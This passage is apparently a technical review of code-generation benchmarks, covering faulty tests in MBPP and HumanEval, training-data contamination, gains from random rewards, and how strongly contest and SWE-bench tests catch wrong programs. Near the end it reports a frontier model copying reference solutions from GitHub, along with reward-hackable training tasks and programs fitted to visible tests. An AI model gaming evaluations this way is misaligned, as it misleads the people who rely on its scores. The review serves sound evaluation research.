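A program that passes the original tests and fails an extra one looks like a false pass. Often it isn't. Zhang collected 2,821 such programs while training a small model on MBPP's original tests, and classified all of them under written rules, with a person deciding the disputed cases. Only 47.6% were confirmed to be wrong. The others failed because of faulty expected outputs, invalid inputs, conventions that the task doesn't mention, or time limits. These five tasks show the main kinds of trouble:

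| MBPP task | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 806, longest run of capital letters | The reference solution overwrites its running maximum. For "Aaa" the tests expect 0, but the answer is 1. Of the 102 extra tests, 48 demand outputs that a correct program doesn't give. |
| 267, a sum of squares | The contract requires a whole number, but three inputs are decimals such as 1000000.0, which crash programs written for whole numbers. |
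| 639, removing names that start with a lowercase letter | The reference solution also requires the rest of each name to be in lower case, so programs that follow the description fail 38 of 111 tests. |
| 771, balanced brackets | One test uses an empty string, and the description doesn't settle whether that counts as balanced. |
| 781 | Correct but slow programs run out of time on very large inputs. |

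A program that fails a faulty test may still be wrong. For task 771, 60 of the 81 programs failed only the empty-string test, but the other 21 failed for other reasons and were wrong. Having the result of every test helps distinguish the two groups.

The 47.6% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. It started at 69% and fell as Zhang revised the rules to excuse more failures. It also depends heavily on a few tasks with many failing programs. When each task counts equally, an average of 81% of the failing programs were wrong. So the extra tests are correct for most tasks, and repairing or removing a small number of bad ones would eliminate many of the false failures.

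When every program fails a task's extra tests, the task may be bad, but Zhang warns that the programs may instead share a mistake. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP tasks on roughly the basis that every program failed them. A rule like this would have removed Task 11, which Austin and colleagues' best model got wrong in the same way every time, and it was the one task that exposed the error. Someone has to read the description and decide whether the task is bad, preferably without knowing whether the program came from before or after training.

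*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* makes two mistakes in its own example of MBPP's faults, a task about whether all the dictionaries in a list are empty. It prints a test that expects "true" for the list `[{1,2},{},{}]` and labels the test wrong. It then calls a program wrong for returning "false" on `[{},{},[1]]`, because `[1]` isn't a dictionary and so doesn't count. But `{1,2}` is a set in Python, not a dictionary, so by the same reasoning the first test is right. The report also presents the program as a wrong one that the printed tests let through, but the program returns "false" on `[{1,2},{},{}]` and so fails the first test.

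EvalPlus corrects faults as users report them, but the process isn't finished. In June 2024 it replaced the reference solutions for tasks 459, 102 and 559, according to its change log. Task 102 asks for a name to be converted to "camel case", and a copy of the correction script on Hugging Face shows that the new solution turns `python_program` into `pythonProgram`. Some programmers also call `PythonProgram` camel case, but that answer would not match. Zhang cites a 2026 report about the same task, which is more recent than the latest numbered release of EvalPlus, from October 2024. Anyone re-scoring a model today should therefore check the project's issue tracker before counting a failed task as the model's error.

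### Where the expected outputs come from

EvalPlus uses a language model only to suggest test inputs. The expected outputs come from reference solutions that people wrote, rewrote and kept correcting after release. A suggested input may be useless or invalid, but it can't be wrong in the way an expected output can, and the contracts remove many of the invalid ones. So although EvalPlus produces tests automatically, its success doesn't show that a model can reliably write its own tests.

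A model that writes complete tests during training must also supply the expected outputs, often from the problem description alone. Suppose ChatGPT had written the tests for problem 58 by running its own program. The input [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] would then have the expected output [8, 1, 6], so the test would reject every correct program and accept ChatGPT's wrong one. Mutating the input a thousand times would add another wrong test each time the program returned its output in the wrong order.

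Tests that a model writes for itself also lack contracts, the conditions that define valid inputs. A test may therefore use an input that the problem excludes and fail a correct program for how it handles that input. EvalPlus needed people to write these conditions for half of HumanEval's problems. Doing the same for a training set could take far more work, since it can contain many thousands of problems.

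Some training systems, such as *Code-A1*, have reference solutions. EvalPlus's results are relevant to them, including the finding that about one in nine of HumanEval's original solutions was defective. The basic version of ZeroCoder has no reference solutions, and EvalPlus's results don't show whether ZeroCoder's tests are right. Re-scoring its programs on HumanEval+ would show how well the trained coder does on those 164 problems, but not whether the tests that rewarded it were right.

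## Checking whether the model has already seen the problems

Extra tests can show that a program is wrong, but not whether the model worked out a correct program or remembered it from its training data. The presence of benchmark problems, solutions or tests in that data is called contamination. HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, so a model may well remember their solutions. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for HumanEval's prompts and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99 times.

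### Three kinds of exposure

A model that has memorised solutions can keep a high score whatever effect the training reward had. If it recalls correct programs for 40% of the problems, and a faulty reward lowers its score on the rest by 5 points, its benchmark score falls by only 3 points. Recall can also produce a false gain. If the model has memorised a solution but usually writes something else, any training that makes it recite the solution more often will raise its score, even if the reward doesn't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

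Memorising tests inflates a tester's test accuracy, the share of its tests that a reference solution passes. A tester that has memorised `assert remove_Occ("hello","l") == "heo"` gets credit for it without working out the answer, and may do much worse on problems it has never seen. It also misses the cases that the benchmark's tests miss, such as the one in Task 11.

The third kind doesn't require the model to have memorized anything, because MBPP's usual prompt includes the asserts. The coder can fit its program to them, and the tester can copy them if it gets the same prompt. If a tester copies three correct asserts and adds two of its own, one of which is wrong, 80% of its tests are correct, but only 50% of those it wrote itself. A tester could also copy the examples in HumanEval's problem descriptions. The description of the problem that sums the numbers from 1 to n has five examples,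 and each could become a correct test.

### Searching the training data

If the training data is public, one can search it for the benchmark. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections, The Pile and The Stack, for the reference solutions. They compared each solution with the collection's text character by character, then ran a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names on the 500 closest matches. A perfect match on either measure counted as "seen". By this standard, The Stack contained solutions to 18.9% of HumanEval and 20.8% of MBPP's 500 test problems, even though its developers had filtered it to remove both benchmarks. The Pile contained solutions to 12.2% and 3.6%, respectively.

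Models might do better on seen problems just because those problems are easy. Riddell and colleagues could check this on MBPP by comparing a model trained on The Stack with one trained on The Pile:

| Model | Training data | 104 problems with solutions in The Stack | Other 396 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | The Stack | 71.2% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B | The Pile | 11.5% | about 22% |

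The last figure follows from the model's overall score of 19.6%. The 104 problems were harder than average for the model that hadn't seen them, so exposure probably explains why StarCoderBase did so well on them. The evidence is weaker for HumanEval. StarCoderBase scored 64.5% on the problems it had seen and 22.6% on the others, but the Pile also contained about half of the seen problems, so there is no comparable control.

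The search can miss matches and report false ones. It looks for only one solution per problem, and only in part of each collection, so it misses other correct solutions. It also scored two programs as a perfect match even though one counts the numbers less than or equal to zero and the other counts those greater than or equal to zero.

Developers usually filter training data with a simpler method, which removes documents that share a run of text with a benchmark, such as 13 consecutive words or 50 characters. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how easily a rewritten problem escapes this. They had a language model rewrite HumanEval with different names, coding style and implementations, or translate it into other programming languages. They then trained two CodeLlama models on the results:

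| Training data | CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |
| Rewritten in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |

A filter that looks for ten-word overlaps caught none of the rewritten problems. Yang and colleagues did much better by shortlisting similar items and asking GPT-4 whether each was a rewritten copy. This detected nearly all the copies, though half of the test pairs were random and so easy to reject. On real data, the method found rewritten versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca. An OpenAI model wrote that training set's 20,000 examples, so a developer can contaminate a model without copying the benchmark.

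Matton and colleagues saw a possible effect of such synthetic data. When they added a popular synthetic training set to the training data for one of their company's models, its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score did not improve on LBPP, a new benchmark of 161 problems that they had people write from scratch. But LBPP is also harder, so the extra training may have taught the model real skills that only help with easy problems.

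In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found far more overlap in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched all of the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of the earlier data, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Every MBPP problem had at least one "semantic duplicate", a training example that poses the same task or a more general one, or supplies the key idea. Seven filtering methods combined would have removed only 0.57% of these duplicates.

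That doesn't mean Olmo 3 memorised all of MBPP. One of the duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of Python is bound to contain. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on versions of half of the MBPP problems and tested it on both halves:

| Training data | Trained half | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.4% overall | 46.4% overall | 55.3% |
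| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on exact copies mostly helped on the problems that were copied, which looks like memorisation. Training on semantic duplicates seems to have helped everywhere, including on HumanEval, which looks more like learning to program. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the smaller differences could be chance. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, training on duplicates of half the problems raised scores on the other half by about 10 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Training on part of a benchmark and testing on the rest therefore can't safely rule out contamination.

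### When the training data is secret

Most studies that train a coder and a tester use Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download the models but not their training data, so researchers must look for signs in the models' output that they have memorized the problems.

One method is to show the model the beginning of a problem and see whether it can supply the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, without seeing the full question. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2%, and the paper reports similar memorisation in Qwen3. These figures are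 strong evidence that the Qwen models had memorised some of the mathematics problems, but they don't measure how much of HumanEval or MBPP the models have memorised.

Matton and colleagues gave a commercial model parts of HumanEval prompts that left the task unclear, and it still produced the exact reference solution. But a model trained on rewritten problems may fail to complete the original text, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a negative result doesn't rule out contamination.

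Another method compares the model's program with the reference solution. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases, measures the share of 12-token runs in the model's code that also appear in the reference solution (a token is a word or a piece of one). For Claude Fable 5, this share was above 50% on 30 tasks and above 75% on 13, while eight other models never exceeded 50%. The method suits long programs better than the short ones in MBPP, because two programmers could easily write the same three lines independently.

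Evaluators can also alter the problems and see whether the score drops. Changing the numbers isn't always enough, because Yang and colleagues found training and test problems in a mathematics benchmark that differed only in their numbers. A model could memorise the method and apply it to the new values. Rewriting the story in each problem as well makes the check stricter, but the score may then drop because the new wording is harder, not because the model had memorised the originals.

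Statistical detectors can also miss contamination. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) found that most recent models fell below its threshold for heavy contamination, and that the largest models tended to score much lower than smaller ones. It suggests that large models rely less on memory whether or not their training data overlaps with the benchmark, so a low score on this detector can't rule out overlap. Contamination can also enter during reinforcement learning, after the stage that many detectors examine. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a method for this case that asks the model for a second, different answer and checks whether its pattern of uncertainty is suspiciously similar to that of the first.

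### Problems newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a problem first published after its cutoff, the date of its latest training data. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) adds new programming problems over time, each with a date, so an evaluator can choose a window that begins after the model's cutoff. Fan and colleagues use such a date window to evaluate ZeroCoder.

The mathematics results are an example of a change at the cutoff. Given 60% of each problem from the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems (20%) exactly. It completed none of the 30 problems from the 2025 edition.

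For a model trained on its own tests, the window of evaluation problems must begin after the original model's training cutoff and after the dates of the reinforcement learning problems and any synthetic data, which may be more recent. The window also expires, because problems that were new to a 2024 model may be in the training data of a 2026 model.

A lower score on newer problems doesn't prove contamination, since the newer problems may be harder. Comparing how much training raises the scores on old and new problems is more informative. If training adds 10 points on problems from before the cutoff and 1 point on those after it, recall could plausibly explain most of the gain on the older problems. Training may also improve scores less on harder problems, so the two sets should be similar in difficulty.

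LBPP avoids the cutoff problem in another way, by using problems that annotators wrote and checked against the web. GPT-4o scored 90% on HumanEval and 63% on LBPP, but this gap reflects difficulty as well as contamination, because the annotators kept only problems that a strong model had failed. Changes in ranking, such as Mistral Large's drop from first of 28 models on HumanEval to fifth on LBPP, are better evidence of contamination. Newer models may have trained on LBPP too, now that it is public.

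### Gains from random rewards

If a model already has the answers or a good method for finding them, even a meaningless reward may bring them out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
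|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

Training with the second reward resembles training on self-written tests, because the model's own answers determine what counts as correct. It produced a 27-point gain, but rewarding wrong answers worked nearly as well, so we can infer very little from the gain about how well the model judged its answers.

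Other models mostly didn't respond this way. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models in the study, the rewards other than the correct-answer reward changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's existing tendency to write code when solving mathematics problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to more than 90%.

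A random reward can strengthen a habit because of clipping, a limit on how far GRPO moves the probability of each token. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can move to 0.4 or 0.6 before the limit takes effect. For a token with probability 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, only the lower limit can take effect, and on average the likely token becomes more likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the steady gain disappeared, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

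Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains on MATH-500 to contamination. They generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and trained the same model on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. This shows that a random reward isn't enough on these problems, but it doesn't show that memorised answers caused the gains on MATH-500. By their own analysis, the model gave its tokens lower probabilities on the longer arithmetic problems, so clipping would have had little effect there.

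They also found that Qwen2.5-Math did much worse with its official chat format than with the plain question, and that much of its apparent gain from training only made up this difference. A model's score on code could likewise rise just because it learned to stop surrounding its programs with text that breaks them.

The dispute is still open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training problems don't appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data, but the model could still have memorised the test problems. Gupta and Joshi add a third explanation, that strong models from any family can benefit from random rewards, and cite gains on models other than Qwen. They conclude that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

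All of these experiments measured mathematics. The closest one on code is *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Coder with a reward for correct syntax, whether or not the program solved the problem:

| Benchmark | No reward | Syntax reward |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 89.6% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| MBPP | 82.5% | 84.4% |
| MBPP+ | 70.9% | 71.7% |
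| LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 29.5% |

These changes are small enough to be due to chance. But rewarding valid syntax is different from rewarding at random. A good coding model probably writes valid Python nearly every time, so most groups of programs would receive equal rewards and the model would learn nothing from them. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that Qwen's coding scores are subject to the effect seen in mathematics.

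The most direct check is to train the same model for the same number of steps with random rewards. If its benchmark score rises nearly as much as it does with rewards from self-written tests, the gain is almost no evidence that those tests were good. Repeating both runs on a model from another family would also help, because Shao and colleagues found large differences between families.

### Why weak tests need a separate check

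More tests and newer problems fix different faults:

| Fault | More tests on the same problems | Newer problems with few tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model recites a correct solution | Don't reveal it | Remove the advantage |
| The model writes a wrong program that passes weak tests | Can reveal it | Can miss it |
| The model fits its program to tests in the prompt | Can reveal it | Can miss it if the prompt includes all the tests |

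Extra tests can catch a memorised solution only if it is wrong, because a correct one passes them all. For example, MBPP's own solution for counting the positive numbers in a list also counts zeros, so a test that includes a zero could catch a model that reproduces it.

Contamination can make weak tests look strong. A model that reproduces correct solutions from memory writes fewer wrong programs, so fewer of its programs pass the original HumanEval tests but fail the extra ones in HumanEval+. If the gap between its two scores narrows after training, the model may have become better at writing correct programs, or it may be reproducing more solutions from memory.

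New problems can still have poor tests. LBPP has a median of four tests per problem and includes them all in the prompt, so a program written to fit those tests can pass without solving the problem. LiveCodeBench's tests also have gaps, which selecting problems by date doesn't fix.

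## Choosing a benchmark with stronger hidden tests

Anyone judging a trained model needs a benchmark on which its score can still change noticeably and whose tests rarely pass incorrect programs or fail correct ones. The first is easy to look up, but the second takes more work because most benchmarks come without error rates, and the papers that measure these rates use different programs and definitions.

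### How much room is left

The best models have almost no room left to improve on HumanEval. Amrollahi and colleagues call it effectively saturated and note that most announcements of new frontier models no longer include it. When researchers train models on tests the models wrote themselves, they usually use smaller models, which have more room to improve. The Qwen2.5-Coder model in the syntax-reward experiment initially failed 26 problems on HumanEval+, some perhaps because of faulty tests, and about 70% of the problems on LiveCodeBench.

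Contest problems leave more. In early 2026 Ma and colleagues, who built the agentic verifier, scored two Qwen3 reasoning models on five collections. The last column is the standard error of the smaller model's score with one program per problem:

| Collection | Problems | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-235B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, from February 2025 | 175 | 66.2% | 74.7% | 3.6 points |
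| USA Computing Olympiad | 307 | 62.8% | 75.4% | 2.8 points |
| Recent Codeforces contests | 64 | 33.2% | 39.7% | 5.9 points |
| OJBench | 232 | 28.9% | 37.1% | 3.0 points |
| ICPC-Eval | 118 | 16.6% | 23.6% | 3.4 points |

Much stronger models have come out since, and they probably have less room to improve on LiveCodeBench than this, though a small model still has plenty.

### Where the AlphaCode figures come from

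Papers that measure a benchmark's tests use terms from classification. "True negative rate" and "detection rate" both mean 1 − f, the share of wrong programs that the tests reject. "True positive rate" and "recall" mean 1 − g, the share of correct programs that they accept. "Precision" is 1 − q, the share of passing programs that are correct.

Two older figures often turn up in this literature: 60% of the programs that pass the tests of APPS, a large problem collection, are wrong, and 46% of those that pass CodeContests are correct but too slow. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, repeat both. The source is *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests. For each collection, its team took 50 problems that a small model had solved and read one passing program per problem:

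| Collection | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests before adding tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The 46% includes the wrong programs, so only 42% were correct but slow. The 60% is based on 50 programs, so its 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%. The model also had 10,000 tries per problem for APPS and a million for CodeContests, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed. With that many tries, a wrong program is more likely to pass weak tests, so these percentages probably overstate the share of wrong programs counted as correct in a pass@1 score.

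The drop from 62% to 4% came from adding mutated inputs, much as EvalPlus does, and from discarding problems with too few tests. AlphaCode's team kept a mutated input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output on it. Slow programs still passed because the tests lacked large inputs. Codeforces, the contest site that supplied many of the problems, doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, and swapping characters in a short input doesn't lengthen it.

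Large test inputs matter more for programs written by models than for those written by people. He et al. found that 30.0% of the wrong programs from three models failed by running out of time, compared with 14.9% of the wrong programs from people. One of their examples asks for the sum of the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately is fast on random trees, which are shallow, but far too slow on a tree that is one long chain. To catch it, the tests need such a chain and a time limit that a correct program can meet on a busy machine.

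### What HardTests measured

HardTests (He et al.) is a collection of 26,600 contest problems with test inputs generated by programs that GPT-4o wrote. Some programs draw random inputs within the allowed range. Others produce inputs that have a particular answer, so that a solution that always prints "No" can't pass, or inputs designed to break a specific naive solution. The expected outputs come from up to eight human-written solutions, and two of them must agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

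To check the tests, they sampled 10 programs per problem from each of three models on 1,253 problems and compared the verdicts with those of the official tests or the contest site. The table shows q, the share of passing programs that were wrong, by difficulty:

| Programs and tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly | 12% | 56% | 71% | 92% |
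| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeContests | 7% | 36% | 61% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, TACO | 4% | 24% | 46% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HardTests | 5% | 5% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, TACO | 0.2% | 3% | 9% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, HardTests | 1% | 3% | 6% | 18% |

In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues count about 4,000 problems with five or fewer tests in a verified version of TACO, another large collection of contest problems. On the hardest problems, 82% of the 7B model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong. HardTests roughly halved that to a still high 44%. These percentages are rough because the 7B model seems to have solved very few problems at that level. Tests with inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly did worst, even though human solutions supplied the outputs. However, there were only about ten of these tests per problem.

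TACO also rejected about a quarter of GPT-4o's correct programs, compared with 3.5% for HardTests. On programs written by people, HardTests' average precision was slightly lower than TACO's (79.1% versus 81.5%), but it still rejected far fewer correct programs. The results for model-written programs matter more when evaluating a model.

### Detection rate and verifier accuracy

Tests can reject 90% of wrong programs on average and still let at least one through on most problems. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than the agentic verifier, therefore uses two measures. Detection rate is the average share of known wrong programs that fail at least one test. Verifier accuracy is the share of problems whose tests reject every known wrong program.

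They compiled TCGBench, a set of contest problems with wrong programs that people had submitted. Their own method, SAGA, shows a language model ten correct human solutions, along with failed submissions paired with the same person's corrected version. The model writes scripts that generate inputs likely to expose such mistakes, and a reference solution supplies the outputs. On 270 recent problems, with 50 tests each, the results were:

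| How the tests were made | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain, in which a model writes inputs and outputs | 68.31% | 11.88% |
| EvalPlus's method | 71.12% | 15.15% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.07% | 16.72% |
| SAGA | 90.62% | 32.58% |

Each problem had about 41 wrong programs. If SAGA's tests caught each one independently with a probability of 0.906, they would catch all of them on fewer than 2% of problems. They actually did so on 33%, so the misses cluster in certain problems. A benchmark with a good average can still have problems where wrong programs pass easily.

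The same group compared SAGA's tests with those of LiveCodeBench version 6 on about 100 AtCoder problems, using 40 tests per problem. SAGA's tests detected 93.44% of the wrong programs, compared with 78.85% for LiveCodeBench's. Verifier accuracy was 30.39% with SAGA's tests and 19.61% with LiveCodeBench's. With SAGA's tests, the average pass@1 of several models fell by about a tenth, and two Qwen2.5 models swapped places in the ranking.

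Those wrong programs were written by people, whose mistakes are more varied than models' mistakes. But Ma, Zhang and colleagues also submitted model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, a site with its own private tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of them on medium problems and 40% on hard ones. This gap is serious because many people treat LiveCodeBench as the strong alternative to HumanEval.

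More random tests would close only part of it, because tests from one generator tend to catch the same programs. If one test catches a wrong program with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between tests, Ma and colleagues approximate the detection rate of n tests as

```
n_eff = n / ( 1 + (n − 1) ρ )
detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff
```

If each test has a 10% chance of catching a wrong program (p = 0.1) and the correlation between tests is 0.05 (ρ = 0.05), 50 tests catch 78% of wrong programs and 1,000 tests catch 87%. Adding more tests never raises this above 88%. The model is rough, but the measurements level off in the same way.

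Detection rates from different papers aren't comparable, because each rate depends on which wrong programs the tests were run on. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, note that most wrong submissions repeat a few common errors, which even mediocre tests catch. They recorded which official tests each wrong program fails as a row of zeros and ones, then selected programs whose rows were linearly independent and overlapped as little as possible. This left 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the original submissions. The best combination of model and test-writing method rejected only about 60% of them. Equally good tests could therefore have a 90% detection rate on ordinary submissions and a 60% rate on this set.

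### Tests aimed at particular programs

On Codeforces, contestants can "hack" a rival's program by finding an input that breaks it. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automates this with an agent that reads a program, runs small experiments on it, and writes code to generate an input meant to break it. The agent doesn't supply the expected output. A hack counts only if the input obeys the problem's rules, the standard solution handles it, and the target program fails.

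They started from *CodeContests+* (2025), a rebuilt set of tests for CodeContests whose developers had checked it against up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions per problem. Shi and colleagues call the extended version CodeContests++. They scored it and four older sets on 2,000 problems, half of which need a special checker, usually because several answers are acceptable. J is 1 − f − g:

| Tests | f, ordinary problems | g | J | f, special checker | g | J |
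|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 1.0% | 0.75 | 22.3% | 15.3% | 0.62 |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 1.7% | 0.78 | 24.6% | 13.4% | 0.62 |
| TACO | 16.3% | 3.5% | 0.80 | 14.5% | 17.3% | 0.68 |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 4.0% | 0.82 | 16.0% | 3.4% | 0.81 |
| CodeContests++ | 3.7% | 4.1% | 0.92 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.92 |

If f and g stay constant, a one-point change in the share of correct programs changes the benchmark score by J points. With CodeContests' tests and a special checker, a 5-point fall in that share would lower the score by about 3 points.

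TACO rejects more wrong programs than HardTests here. People wrote these submissions, and He and colleagues also found TACO slightly ahead on human-written programs, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The last row probably makes the tests look better than they are. Shi and colleagues had their agent target wrong submissions that the existing tests had accepted, and they don't describe using a separate set of wrong programs for the final score. They also argue that a slightly higher g reflects rigour, because some "correct" submissions contain hidden bugs. Some surely do, and experts found all 600 of the hacks they sampled to be valid. But if the official verdicts are right, those rejections are false fails, and we can't tell from the table whether they are.

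The correction to models' scores was modest. On the harder tests, pass@1 fell by 1.7 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and by 3.5 points for Qwen3-32B without reasoning. Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 0.2 points ahead of GPT-5 Mini to 0.2 points behind. The paper calls this a rank reversal, but the change is far too small to mean anything.

Adding tests can also make false fails the bigger problem. *CodeContests-O* (2026) raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 81.52% with the original CodeContests tests to 90.89%, but its tests also reject 10.6% of correct programs. It reports that just using three or five times as many tests in CodeContests+ caught more wrong programs but rejected more correct ones. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from leading programming competitions, reports no errors of either kind on the solutions its developers collected. Experts aimed for that standard when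 they curated the tests, so this result is weak evidence that the tests would catch a new model's mistakes.

### When a lower score isn't evidence of better tests

In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) refined their tests over several rounds. They collected 64 programs per problem from eight models and ran them on the current tests. They then gave a language model five of the programs with their results, and it wrote new tests. In one step, the five included the two best programs and three whose results differed strongly, and the model looked for cases that the existing tests didn't cover. In the other step, the five behaved almost identically, and at least one had to pass each new test and at least one had to fail it. After three rounds, the average number of tests had risen from 10.76 to 35.04 and pass@1 had fallen from 43.80% to 31.22%.

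Some of that 12.6-point drop may come from wrong tests rather than from removing false passes. The new tests are asserts, so the model that wrote them also chose the expected outputs, and a wrong expected output lowers pass@1 just as a good test does. The main safeguard discards any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass. It would keep a wrong test that 15% of programs pass and discard a correct test that catches a mistake in 95% of them, so it could remove a test that exposes a common mistake, as in Task 11. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score alone doesn't show that the tests are better, and point instead to improved discrimination between programs and to their training results.

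The agentic verifier of Ma and colleagues avoids the problem of wrong outputs by searching for a valid input on which two programs disagree, without determining which is right. In the adjacent-pairs problem, where each removal scores the difference between the two numbers, it exposed the wrong program with the list [98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96]. Removing 98 and 77 scores 21, and removing 86 and 25 scores 61. This makes 2 and 79 neighbours, and removing them scores 77. The correct total is 159, but the wrong program returned 167.

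An evaluator could use the same method to compare programs that a model wrote before and after training, where both pass the benchmark. A person then has to work out the right answer only for the inputs on which the two programs disagree. The method would miss a mistake that both programs share, so it is useful to add a third program from an unrelated model.

### Benchmarks built from real codebases

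SWE-bench gives a model a codebase and a report of a bug or missing feature, and the model writes a patch. The tests come from the developers' own fix, and at least some of them must fail before that fix and pass after it. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) observes that the developer who writes such a test already has the fix and usually wants to keep the bug from coming back, not to reject every wrong patch.

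SWE-bench Verified is a screened subset of 500 tasks, and Amrollahi and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that labs use to present new models. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), 93 annotators reviewed 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests. Despite the benchmark's name, they checked only whether the tests reject valid patches, not whether they accept incorrect ones.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that when a later project, SWE-ABS, strengthened the tests, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or 20%. In the project's first version, the added tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the reference patch that another correct patch might not share, and the team had to revise or remove them. The 20% is therefore an estimate that depends on the repaired tests being right. OpenAI later had engineers review 138 of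 the 500 tasks, with at least six reviews per task, and found further mismatches between tests and descriptions. It had chosen those tasks because models' results on them were inconsistent, so they don't represent all 500.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is a newer option. An automated audit of the original 731 tasks flagged 387 for revision. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also reports that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The new version cuts off network access, removes the codebase's history, and undoes any changes the model makes to the tests.

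Even so, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) classified 23 of the 100 tasks it sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2 as wrong or hackable, and repaired all 23. It also examined 5,016 rewarded solutions from SWE-smith, a training collection, and judged 324 to be wrong fixes. In another collection, it found two tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same change, so a patch that ignored the reported bug would have passed.

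Other audits of training tasks show how much the answer depends on what one counts:

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, on SWE-bench Verified | Passing patches that fail stronger tests | 20% |
| *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, on SWE-smith | Rewarded solutions that are wrong | 6% |
| *Arctic-SWE*, 17,861 tasks | Tasks on which a plausible wrong patch passes | 30% |
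| *Arctic-SWE*, the same tasks | Tasks whose tests demand something the report never mentions | 7% |
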